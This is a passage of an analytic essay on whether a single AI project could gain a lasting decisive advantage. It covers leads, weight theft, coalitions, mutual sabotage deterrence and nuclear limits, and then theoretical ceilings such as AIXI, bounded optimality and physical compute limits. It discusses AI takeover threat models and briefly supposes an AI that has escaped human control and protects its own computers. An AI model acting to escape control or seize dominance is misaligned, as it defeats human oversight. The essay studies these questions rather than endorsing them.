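Leads in AI are currently short. Epoch AI (2026) counts 17 changes at the top of its capabilities index from February 2024 through June 2026, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks. Edwards and Emberson (May 2026) estimate that open models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind the best models.

By Kokotajlo's conversion, a seven-week lead would equal a 30-year lead during the Industrial Revolution only if progress were more than 200 times as fast as it was then. A four-month lead would do so only if progress were 90 times as fast. Present leads are therefore at or below the bottom of his range.

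These figures do not measure exactly what he had in mind. A developer loses the top place as soon as another does slightly better, and may regain it a few weeks later. The index also covers only models with published test results. A company that had "gone quiet" would keep its best model for its own research, so its lead could be much longer than the index suggests.

Short gaps could also grow. Developers are close together partly because they sell access to their models, publish some of their methods and hire one another's staff, and a company could stop selling access and publishing at any time. Even a constant four-month lead would matter more once AI did most of the research, because each month would bring much more progress. A leader with rising income might also buy enough chips to run experiments that nobody else could afford.

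No developer has yet turned a brief lead into a lasting one. But most of this record comes from a time when people still did most AI research, so it is weak evidence of what would happen after AI took over that work.

### Stealing and imitating models

A rival can copy a trained AI much faster than it can copy a factory. Training produces a long list of numbers called *weights*, and anyone who steals them and has suitable chips can run the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that AI companies cannot currently stop a state from stealing their models. On the five-level security scale they cite, only level 5 protects against a well-resourced state that makes the theft a top priority. Experts generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and a few months of quick fixes are very unlikely to get them to level 4 or 5.

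Some companies may already have lost their secrets. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that security experts at major AI laboratories had told him the Chinese Communist Party had probably penetrated those laboratories. His account is second-hand and the experts are anonymous, but it fits the low security ratings.

The possibility of stealing model weights also weakens Kokotajlo's Soviet example. Soviet scientists who had the plans for a bomb still had to produce the plutonium, whereas stolen weights can run on chips the thief already owns. A state that stole the leader's newest model every six months would never be more than about six months behind, however fast the leader worked. Theft alone would not put it ahead, but it could use each stolen model to build a better one if it had the skill and chips.

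A rival may not need to break in. It can use ordinary paid access to collect answers from the leader's model and train its own model on them, a method called *distillation*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention recent accusations that a competitor had done this. A leader could prevent it by not selling access to anyone, but would then lose the income that was supposed to buy more chips.

Tighter security also has drawbacks. *The Manhattan Trap* considers measures such as disconnecting computers from outside networks and keeping staff under intense surveillance. These could drive away talented researchers and would probably concentrate the project in a few places, where a single attack could destroy it. Better AI may eventually make networks easier to defend, but it may help attackers just as much.

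A leader that prevented all theft would still face rivals developing their own ideas. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* adds that these rivals would need only enough power to resist the leader, which usually takes less time to acquire than the power to dominate.

### Rivals that join forces

The dominance claim is about all rivals combined, so much depends on whether they would combine. In Kokotajlo's model, if two of the nine rivals share everything with each other and still publish half, each gains 61 innovations a year, more than the leader's 57. If the leader publishes nothing, three rivals have to share in this way to outpace it, and each then gains 60. If all nine share everything among themselves and nothing with the leader, each gains at least 90 a year while the leader gains 12.

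Kokotajlo replies that a coalition to share AI research would be harder to form than a trade embargo. In his view, research progress depends on rare, clever people talking face to face, while an economy depends on the actions of millions. His argument is plausible for research ideas, but much less so for computing power, which allies could pool by contract. If experiments limit progress more than ideas do, a coalition could achieve a lot without its researchers meeting.

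Secrecy may be the bigger obstacle. An alliance of nine organisations has more people who could leak its secrets than a single organisation does, and the leader can still buy any product the allies sell openly. A member might also accept a private offer from the leader, such as early access to its AI. Governments can take years to negotiate an alliance, which could be too late. In Sytsma's simulations of competing economies, the same intervention achieved more while the gap between them was small.

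Kokotajlo also replies that a successful coalition would itself be a project, so one project would still have a decisive advantage. His definition allows this, but it makes the conclusion much weaker, because an alliance of most of the world's AI developers would be very different from a single company or a single AI. He partly concedes this, since he thinks it would be a stretch to call the world economy a project that dominates the world. But he adds that a few people might still control a broad coalition's AI project.

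### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Rivals who cannot catch up may try to slow the leader down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to do this to any rival that seeks sole control of superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because the victim could destroy the attacker in return. Under MAIM, a state holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

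Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a state with the only superintelligence might overwhelm all the others, but they doubt that any state would get that far. Its rivals would have reason to act whether or not it could control the AI, because either the state or the AI could threaten their survival.

Rivals could begin with espionage, move on to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and as a last resort physically attack data centres. They might also threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Protecting data centres would be difficult. Building a large one deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual and would push total spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and the project would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

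Only one rival has to succeed at sabotage to stop the project. If three rivals each had an independent, even chance of stopping it, the project would have only a one in eight chance of getting past all three. For these reasons, Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the situation states are in, whether or not anyone has negotiated it.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states would have to work to keep deterrence stable. In 1972, the superpowers signed a treaty to limit missile defences, because a state that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest similar understandings for AI. States would agree not to fortify their data centres, make clear in advance how they would respond to each kind of provocation, and build large data centres far from cities. Inspections would let them distinguish a bid for superintelligence from a company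 running a chatbot. AI systems might carry out the inspections and report only whether a site complied, to keep its secrets safe.

Kokotajlo now favours openness as well. Lawfare describes "AI 2040", a plan he wrote with many co-authors, in which the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent in order to avoid a race.

### Whether rivals would notice and act in time

Sabotage prevents dominance only if a rival recognises the dangerous project early enough, has the means to disrupt it, and is willing to use them. Rivals can easily see large data centres, but they can't tell from the buildings what the computers inside are doing. A company could start automating its own research in the same data centres it uses to serve customers.

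Rivals find it harder to time a response as research speeds up. Hendrycks and colleagues note that even a tenfold speedup from automated research could fit a decade of AI development into a year. At that pace, a government that took six months to notice, debate and act would be responding to a system five years out of date.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that MAIM is the default, arguing that it depends on what the participants believe about one another. A state will hold back only if it expects some rival to take superintelligence seriously, try to stop the project, and either succeed or start a total war. North Korea bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons, and it was right. Superintelligence is much harder to define than a bomb, so governments would find it easier to persuade themselves that nothing urgent was happening.

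Mowshowitz also questions how much sabotage would achieve. Human saboteurs may become less effective as AIs do more of the work and check it for errors, and he is unsure what a delay of a few months would be worth.

The value of sabotage depends on how close the rivals are. A saboteur that is two months behind takes the lead if it delays the leader by three months. If it is two years behind, the same delay changes very little, and it would have to repeat the attack many times to catch up. Sabotage is therefore most useful in a close race, where no one is near dominance. The exception is a race so fast that a two-month lead would be decisive, in which case a three-month delay could matter enormously.

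Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to slow AI rather than stop it. Algorithms and chips would keep improving, and developers might eventually be able to spread training across many smaller sites, which would leave no large data centre to attack. They also worry that if AI companies become very good at defending their networks, states would have only missiles to threaten one another with. A mistaken belief about what was going on in one data centre could then lead to a strike and even to nuclear war. But they think an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they don't claim to know whether deterrence or a race is more dangerous.

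Sabotage can also help the leader. A state with the best AI would probably have the best hackers, and it could use them to hold back every follower while its own project continued. The same methods that make dominance harder to achieve could therefore help the winner exclude later rivals.

### Why surviving nuclear weapons limit dominance

If a state completes its superintelligence before anyone stops it, some of its rivals would still have nuclear weapons. These can deter the leader without being as advanced as its technology, provided that enough of them would survive a surprise attack and could still be launched. Submarines and mobile launchers serve this purpose because they are hard to find.

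The attacker would have to stop almost every warhead. If a country has 300 and the attacker destroys or intercepts 99 percent of them, three still reach their targets. *The Manhattan Trap* notes that the United States might well win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do so. The attacker would also have to trust its plan without having tried it, since no exercise could reproduce a real attack on every enemy weapon at once.

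To end this kind of deterrence, AI would have to make the weapons findable, stop them in flight, or block the order to launch. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that fast autonomous weapons might knock out an enemy's command systems. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a "transparent ocean" where submarines could no longer hide, and a missile defence that could prevent retaliation. They call the result a strategic monopoly and distinguish it from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its adversaries in other ways but their nuclear deterrents would still work.

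A state with subnuclear dominance could perhaps shut down AI projects in most of the world. It would have to be far more careful with a nuclear power that regarded its own AI project as essential to its survival. Covert sabotage might remain possible, but an ultimatum or an invasion would be extremely risky. The leader would then have overwhelmed many rivals but been unable to exclude them all.

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the need to defeat nuclear deterrence is a reason not to race to superintelligence. Winning the race would bring a decisive military advantage only if superintelligence could defeat that deterrence. In that case, other nuclear powers would regard the project as a threat to their existence and might attack before it was complete. A rival might even prefer a limited strike on data centres, despite the risk of a wider war, to permanent insecurity.

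The paper adds that secrecy poses a dilemma, because rivals who can spy on the project can steal its results and keep pace, while those who can't may attack it. The leader could escape this dilemma only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, did not know how far the project had got, or thought they were likely to win themselves. The paper considers the first condition inconsistent with the reason for racing, and the second unlikely because a project of this size would show up in energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. The third would mean a dangerously close race.

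It also argues that gradual progress would make a decisive advantage less likely, since the losing states would see it coming and have time to respond. *Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that dominance may depend on the size of the gap between two states' AI systems. If AI progress were divided into numbered levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Advocates of racing seem to imagine instead that there is some level at which a system dominates every weaker one, including the one just below it.

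They add that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence without giving anyone control. A government that merely suspected a rival could locate its missiles might keep them ready for immediate launch and react to false alarms. The rival could then make war more likely without improving its own chances of winning.

### Would rivals hold back?

Both papers conclude that racing is a poor choice, but their examples support this to different degrees. Each assigns points to the possible outcomes for a state and its rival.

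| Outcome for the state | *The Manhattan Trap* | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 10 | 3 |
| It races alone | 2 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Under the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*, a state expects 10*p* points if it holds back and 1 + *p* if it races. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so a state needs only a little trust in its rival to prefer it.

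With the other set of points, holding back gives 3*p* and racing gives 1 + 2*p*. Racing is better unless the rival is certain to hold back, in which case the two are equal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only in the strict sense that it is not always better. Their case depends instead on the claim that racing makes a rival more likely to race. If racing made the rival certain to race, it would give 1 point, and holding back would be better if the chance of the rival also holding back were more than one in three.

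Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into specific numbers, and nobody has measured any of these. A leader who believed AI would soon make nuclear retaliation impossible would score racing alone far higher, and might well decide to race.

Nuclear deterrence also has limits unrelated to technology. It protects a country against attack, but not against a competitor that outgrows it economically or gains influence over its government. It also depends on leaders fearing the loss of their cities and people. An AI that had escaped human control might not value either, although it would probably try to protect the computers it ran on.

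### Finding every later project

A leader that had overcome every existing rival, including nuclear powers, would still have to find each new project to keep future developers out. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* points out that a front-runner may not know about some of its competitors, and it can't disable a project it doesn't know about.

This would be easiest at first. If the most capable systems require enormous data centres, the winner could find them in the same ways rivals might have found its own. It could also track the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues propose licences for sales of advanced chips, inspections, and chips that report their location or stop working in the wrong country. Their aim is to keep AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, but a dominant state could use the same tools against everyone. They acknowledge that the chip features would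 not provide perfect security.

The task gets harder over time because a hidden project needs fewer chips to reach the same standard. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that algorithms have become roughly three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 in five years, and better chips would reduce the number further. A police force that watched only the largest data centres would soon miss projects capable of matching the original winner.

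If the winner tried to stop this by banning research on algorithms, it would have to police ideas as well as hardware, and a researcher can work on an idea with a notebook and a few ordinary computers. The winner would also have to keep its own discoveries secret, since any leak could help a hidden project catch up.

Small error rates add up over a long period. Suppose 200 secret projects that would succeed if left alone begin over the following century, and the winner has a 99 percent chance of catching each one in time. If the chances are independent, it has only about a 13 percent chance of catching them all. To raise that to 90 percent, its miss rate could be no higher than about one in 1,900.

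An extremely capable AI might do this well. It could watch far more places than any human police force, and if it controlled all the hardware, it might not need to discover each project. People and other AIs could then run whatever they liked on its machines, within the limits it set on computing power. But it would have to prevent anyone, anywhere, from building their own computer for as long as the exclusion lasted.

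If rivals could settle in space, the winner would have a much larger area to police. The nearest star beyond the sun is more than four light years away. If a group settled there and began a forbidden project, the winner on Earth would not learn of it for at least four years, and its response would take at least four more to arrive. The winner could send copies of itself ahead to enforce the ban there, but it would have to be sure that each copy would keep obeying it after years without supervision.

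## Whether a most capable system exists in theory

Even a winner that kept out every later rival might not be the most capable system possible, and there may be no single most capable system. Several systems might be unbeaten without any of them being the best. Or every system might have a better one, just as every whole number has a larger one. Both cases occur in the mathematical theory of intelligent agents.

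### Unbeaten and best

Suppose three AI agents take two tests, each with a maximum score of 100.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 80 |
| C | 50 | 30 |

A and B both outscore C on both tasks, but A does better than B on task 1 and worse on task 2. No agent in the table beats A or B on both tasks, but neither A nor B beats every other agent. Mathematicians call a ranking like this a *partial order*, because it leaves some pairs unranked. A partial order can have a single best member, but it does not have to. This one would have a best member if it included an agent that scored 95 on both tasks, since that agent would beat all three.

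Weighting the tasks gives each system a single score and usually produces a single winner. If the tasks count equally, B wins by 70 to 65. If task 1 counts for 70 percent of the total, A wins by 75 to 66. A overtakes B once task 1's share passes four sevenths, about 57 percent. C loses under any weights, because A beats it on both tasks.

In direct contests, there may not even be an unbeaten system. Three game-playing programs might be related like rock, paper and scissors, so that each usually beats one of the others and loses to the third. Hibbard (2014) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that incomplete or circular preferences give no basis for choosing a most preferred outcome.

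### Intelligence without a single scale

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly objects to graphs that show intelligence rising along one line from small animals to geniuses and beyond. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly expects AIs to exceed people in many respects, but he thinks no single AI will do everything better, because engineers always face trade-offs and a general-purpose machine cannot outperform specialised ones.

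Kelly's trade-offs apply mainly to designs that use the same resources. A new laptop can be faster and lighter than a 20-year-old one and also store more. A large AI could likewise beat a small one at every task. Kelly was also writing before general-purpose language models overtook many programs built for a single language task.

Kelly's objection has more force against the claim that nothing more powerful could be built. A system at its limit can improve at one task only by getting worse at another, so trade-offs matter most there, and one would expect to find several systems with different strengths. Kelly argues that each dimension of intelligence is probably finite, since every other physical quantity is, and he asks why humans could not already be at the maximum. But a limit on each dimension does not imply that any one system could reach all the limits at once.

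Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of objection in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website for their book. They agree that intelligence is not a single quantity and that AI may run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But they point out that humans are far ahead of chimpanzees even though animal intelligence is not a single quantity either. A similar gap, they argue, could open between AI and people.

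This is a good defence of the dominance claim, because some abilities matter much more than others in a contest. A squirrel's memory for where it buried its acorns does not help it stop a person from cutting down its tree. An AI could likewise overwhelm its rivals while being worse than them at many things that did not affect the outcome. But the example does not support the ceiling claim, because the human lead over chimpanzees is no evidence that nothing could surpass humans.

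### Scoring an agent in every environment

Defining a most capable system requires choosing the weights, preferably in a way that doesn't just reflect personal taste. The best-known attempt is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turns that definition into a formula.

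In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

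Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. They call these *computable*. There are infinitely many, so it is impossible to give them all the same weight, and Legg and Hutter give more to simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight. If task 1 in the table needs a 10-bit program and task 2 a 12-bit one, task 1 counts four times as much, and A beats B by a weighted average of 80 to 64. If the lengths are swapped, B wins by 76 to 50.

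Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. When asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits all four numbers and gives 58 next, but almost nobody would guess that.

Occam's razor is advice about what to believe, but it is not obvious that it should also determine what counts as ability. An AI's owner, for example, may care far more about a complicated chip factory than about a simple game. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The formula is also hard to turn into a practical test because, as Legg and Veness note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), a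 computer can only approach the score's exact value.

### AIXI, the agent at the top of the scale

Hutter had already described an agent, AIXI, that achieves the highest possible score, assuming unlimited computing power. At every turn, AIXI considers all the programs that could have produced what it has seen so far and gives each one a weight that halves with every bit of its length. It then works out which plan would earn the most future reward on average across those programs, takes its first action, observes the result and starts again. In the coin game, a long run of double heads would shift most of the weight to programs that describe biased coins, and AIXI would start guessing two.

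Hutter (2003) writes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that there are strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". AIXI ranks highest on the Legg–Hutter scale because it is designed to maximise the weighted sum that the scale measures. So if one accepts the scale, a most capable agent exists, at least as a mathematical object.

Even AIXI does not get the highest possible reward in every environment, and Hutter gives an example in which no agent could. An agent's first action, 0 or 1, sends it permanently to "heaven", where it gets the full reward on every turn, or to "hell", where it gets nothing. In one environment 0 leads to heaven, and in another 1 does. The agent can't know which environment it is in before it acts, so either choice sends it to hell in one of them.

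In another of his examples, only one of many possible outputs earns a reward, as in guessing a random password. If a million passwords are equally likely, any agent, however intelligent, may guess wrong 999,999 times before finding the right one.

### Every agent is Pareto optimal

We can avoid choosing weights by asking only whether an agent is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A and B are Pareto optimal in the table, and C is not. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal across all computable environments.

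In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in this class of environments, including acting at random and doing nothing.

The proof constructs an environment in which the supposedly worse agent does better. Suppose someone claims that a clever agent does at least as well in every environment as a lazy one that always presses "left", and better in some. If the clever agent does better somewhere, the two must at some point act differently after seeing the same things. The constructed environment replays the events up to that point and then checks the next action. If it is "left", the agent receives the full reward on every later turn. Otherwise it never receives any reward again. The lazy agent does better in this environment, so the claim is false.

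The environment is computable because its program only has to store a finite history and one action. The same method works for any two agents. In the table, this would mean adding a third task on which C scores 100 and the others score 0, so that C would be unbeaten too.

The theorem means that Pareto optimality cannot distinguish the lazy agent from the clever one when the class includes every computable environment, however odd. It does not mean that the two are equally good in any useful sense. Proving a system Pareto optimal in that class therefore provides no evidence that it is as capable as a system can be. On a short list of chosen tasks, the test still excludes agents such as C. Limiting the class to fairly simple environments is not enough to make the test useful, since the environment in the proof needs only a finite number of internal states.

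### The choice of reference machine

If Pareto optimality cannot pick out a best agent, the choice has to rest on the weights, which depend on the programming language used to describe tasks. A task that takes 10 bits to describe in one language may take 12 in another. Theorists fix the language by specifying a *reference machine*, an idealised general-purpose computer that runs the programs.

For many purposes, the choice of machine hardly matters. Any such machine can run a translator for any other, so changing machines lengthens a program by at most the length of the translator. A 1,000-bit translator makes little difference to the complexity of a large file. But the Legg–Hutter formula uses program length as an exponent, so 1,000 extra bits could divide an environment's weight by 2^1000.

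In 2003 Hutter thought that AIXI depended only slightly on the choice of reference machine, but in 2015 he and Jan Leike showed that a bad choice could make it perform very poorly. For any computable policy, however foolish, they design a reference machine that gives a very high weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. With these weights, AIXI follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Since it never deviates, it never discovers that the punishment is imaginary. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI would get only a third of the bits right, which is worse than random guessing.

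As a result, an AIXI built for one reference machine can score close to the minimum on the scale defined by another. Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to suit it.

These machines are contrived, but requiring a natural machine doesn't clearly exclude them, because "natural" has no accepted definition. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily different machines can imitate each other, but his method gave no stable answer. Requiring a short translator to some ordinary machine would mean defining "ordinary" instead. That requirement would also exclude little. For example, if AIXI abandons the foolish policy only when it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the contrived machine can run every program written for the ordinary one with only ten extra bits.

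Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI, but only relative to a choice of machine. The phrase "the most intelligent agent possible" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the machine, just as "the winner" is incomplete in the two-task table.

### No computable agent reaches the top

Even with a fixed reference machine, no one could run AIXI. Its calculation includes infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing their next output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all such programs.

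A program can approach some uncomputable quantities by improving its guess until the guess settles on the right answer, although nobody can tell when that has happened. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI in its usual form cannot be approached even in this way. One reason is that when two actions have exactly the same value, AIXI may take either, but no program can reliably establish that the values are exactly equal rather than very close. Another is that the usual definition of an agent's value over an endless future counts only futures in which the agent survives forever. A program can approach an agent that uses a different definition of value and accepts slightly less than the maximum reward.

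If rewards go on counting indefinitely, no computable agent can match AIXI's score, but one can come as close as we like. It could store AIXI's choices for a large number of steps in a table and then act arbitrarily, since later rewards count for very little. So for every computable agent, another computable agent scores higher. By this measure, and with no limit on memory or computing time, the claim that nothing more powerful could be built is false of any system that a computer could run.

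The improvement might be tiny, however. Infinitely many agents would outscore one that reached 99.99 percent of the maximum, but none by more than about 0.01 percent. A defender of the ceiling claim could fairly say that such an agent was at the ceiling in practice.

Hutter designed a computable agent called AIXItl and claims that it is more intelligent than any other agent whose program is at most *l* bits long and takes at most *t* units of time per turn. But AIXItl itself needs time of the order of *t* × 2^*l* per turn. If *l* is only 100 bits, that is roughly 10^30 times the limit for its rivals. AIXItl can outperform them only because it is exempt from the limits they must meet. Katayama (2018) claims in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* to have surpassed it with a family of computable agents that are free of AIXItl's limits on program length and computing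 time.

### Some problems have no fastest program

A system may also count as most capable because nothing solves the same problems faster. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. His *speedup theorem* covers any computable amount of speed-up, however large. For each amount, there is a problem for which every program that solves it has a rival at least that much faster on all but a finite number of inputs. If the speed-up is exponential, a program that takes about a million steps on one of these inputs has a rival that takes at most 20. That rival has a faster rival, and so on without end. The programs get longer as they get faster, and no general procedure can produce the whole series.

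Blum constructed these problems for the proof, and nobody has shown that useful tasks such as planning or chip design behave this way. But the claim that nothing more powerful could be built would be false if it covered the speed of every computation.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, appears to prove the opposite. He describes a single algorithm that solves any well-defined problem almost as fast as the best program for it. The algorithm starts from a precise description of the problem, such as a correct but slow program. It spends a tenth of its time searching all possible proofs for any showing that another program always gives the same answers within a stated time limit. It spends another tenth calculating those limits for the current input, and the remaining 80 percent running the program with the lowest limit found so far.

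If *t*(*x*) is the proven time limit of any such program on input *x*, Hutter's algorithm takes at most

5 × *t*(*x*) + *d* × (time needed to calculate *t*(*x*)) + *c*

where *d* and *c* depend on the program but not on the input. For example, the standard way to multiply two tables of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about 2*n*³ steps. Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about *n* to the power 2.81. If there is a much faster method that someone could in principle prove correct, Hutter's algorithm will already be within about a factor of five of it on large enough tables, even if no human ever discovers the method.

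The two results are compatible because Hutter's algorithm is guaranteed to nearly match only programs that have a proof of correctness and a proven time limit. When applied to one of Blum's problems, the algorithm is itself a program that solves it, so by Blum's theorem some other program is far faster. That program must lack the necessary proofs, because otherwise Hutter's algorithm would nearly match its speed. Hutter himself says that Blum's theorem makes the restriction essential.

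The algorithm is also useless in practice because *c* is so large. *c* roughly doubles with each additional bit of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about as long as a sentence or two of ordinary text, *c* exceeds 10^300 steps. Hutter ends by asking whether the programs that are fastest on enormous inputs will usually be slow on inputs of practical size, and his examples suggest that they will.

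Blum's theorem applies only when there are infinitely many inputs. For any finite list of inputs, a fastest program exists, because the total running time is a whole number of steps and any collection of positive whole numbers has a smallest member.

### A real machine has a best program

Defenders of the ceiling claim can build on this point. AIXI has unlimited computing power and Blum's faster programs get longer without end, but real computers have a fixed amount of memory. Russell and Subramanian, dissatisfied with definitions of rationality that ignore thinking time, developed a theory of agents for such machines in the 1990s. For example, a chess program that always finds the right move is of little use if it takes 10^50 times too long.

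Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, ask which program does best on a given machine. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that the machine can run would achieve a higher expected score in the given environments. A machine with a fixed memory always has at least one such program, because it can hold only a finite number of programs, and one or more of them must have the highest expected score.

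This deals with most of the earlier difficulties. Once the score is fixed, the weights are fixed too. The otherwise endless series of better agents and faster programs ends when the next one no longer fits in memory. The score can also include deadlines, so that a program gets no credit for good answers that arrive too late.

The argument extends beyond a single machine. Hibbard maintains that finite sets are adequate for describing AI in a finite universe. If physics allows only a finite number of different machines, each of which can run only a finite number of programs, then some combination of machine and program would have the highest score on any measure fixed in advance. The objections from AIXI, Pareto optimality and Blum would not refute this conclusion.

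### Why nobody can point to it

We can know that a best program exists without being able to identify it. Russell and Subramanian give the example of tournament chess on a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which is tiny by modern standards. That memory has 67,108,864 bits, each of which can be 0 or 1, so it can hold any one of 2^67,108,864 different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of these programs has the best expected results against a given population of grandmasters, but Russell and Subramanian do not know which.

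Testing every possible program is infeasible. A computer that tested a billion billion programs every second for a billion years would get through about 3 × 10^34 of them, enough to cover every program up to about 14 bytes long. The 8-megabyte machine has room for programs about 600,000 times that length.

A proof could identify the best program without the search, and in simple cases it does. Russell and Subramanian consider a machine that sorts mail by reading the address on each letter. It has a few decision rules, each with a known quality and running time. If a decision is due after a fixed time, the best program uses the highest-quality rule that finishes before then. This can be proved because there are few rules and their performance is known exactly.

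Such proofs are much harder when the alternatives include every possible program. The problem of multiplying two tables of numbers takes one line to state, but in 2002, more than 30 years after Strassen published his method, Hutter wrote that nobody knew whether a far faster one existed. To prove that an AI was the best possible at scientific research, someone would have to show that no program could do better at a task that nobody can define precisely.

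AIXI is an extreme example of how a best policy can exist without a general method for finding it. If only the first *m* turns count, there are finitely many policies, and the best can be written as a finite list of instructions. So some program acts exactly as AIXI would for those turns. But Leike and Hutter show that no single program can reliably produce the right list for every *m*. An AI could therefore be as capable as possible without its developers, its rivals or the AI itself being able to tell.

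### New hardware and new scores

The best program is also best only for a particular machine and a particular score. The mail sorter shows how easily both can change. Suppose it has the three rules that Russell and Subramanian use in an example:

| Rule | Quality | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 2 seconds |
| Medium | 0.5 | 5 seconds |
| Slow | 0.7 | 7 seconds |

If each decision is due after six seconds, the medium rule is best, because the slow one does not finish in time. On a machine that runs twice as fast, the slow rule takes 3.5 seconds and becomes best. The medium rule was the best the old machine could run within the deadline, and a faster processor made a better rule usable.

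Each added bit of memory doubles the number of possible programs. If the larger machine can still run the old program at the same speed, its best possible score is at least as high as before and may be higher. Even a leader that had the best possible program for its own computers could therefore lose to a rival with a mediocre program and much larger computers. The exception is a task that can already be done perfectly, such as playing noughts and crosses, where many programs already play perfectly and better hardware can't improve on them.

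A change in the score can have the same effect on the original machine. If the deadline is always eight seconds, the slow rule wins with a score of 0.7. If the deadline instead falls at random between zero and ten seconds, the medium rule beats the slow one. It finishes half the time, for an expected score of 0.25, while the slow rule finishes in only 30 percent of cases, for an expected score of 0.21.

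How well an AI does in a contest depends partly on its opponents. The best chess program against one group of players may not be the best against another, because it may exploit mistakes that only the first group makes. If rivals study the leader's methods and change their own, the best possible program against last year's rivals may not be the best against this year's.

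## How much room physics leaves above today's systems

If physics allows only a finite number of machines and programs, some combination of the two must score highest on any fixed measure. This doesn't establish whether the best possible system would be slightly or vastly better than today's. The size of that gap matters because a rival can surpass the leader's system only if a better one is possible.

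Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, tries to estimate how far today's systems are from those limits. It measures the gap in *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A developer that gets ten times as many chips and makes its algorithms ten times as efficient has a hundred times the effective compute. Forethought counts in orders of magnitude so that it can add gains from different sources.

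| Source of growth | Room left, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 |
| Better chip technology | about 6 |
| More chips, using solar energy on Earth | about 5 |
| More chips, using all the sun's energy | about 14 |

On these figures, better software alone could raise effective compute a trillionfold. All three sources together allow an increase of 23 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth, or 32 with all the energy the sun emits. Forethought deliberately leaves out regulation and other human constraints, and warns that progress could slow long before reaching physical limits.

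### The chip calculation

The chip figure has the firmest basis. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which depends on temperature. At room temperature, a joule of energy (roughly what it takes to lift an apple one metre) is enough to erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits.

To convert this into a limit on calculation, Forethought needs to know how many bits a chip erases in each operation. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits. If the answer has 8 bits, the chip has lost at least 8. Forethought allows a little more for intermediate steps and rounds the total to 10, so

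limit = 3 × 10^20 / 10 = 3 × 10^19 operations per joule

Forethought estimates that chips in early 2025 performed about 10^13 operations per joule. The physical limit is about 3 million times higher.

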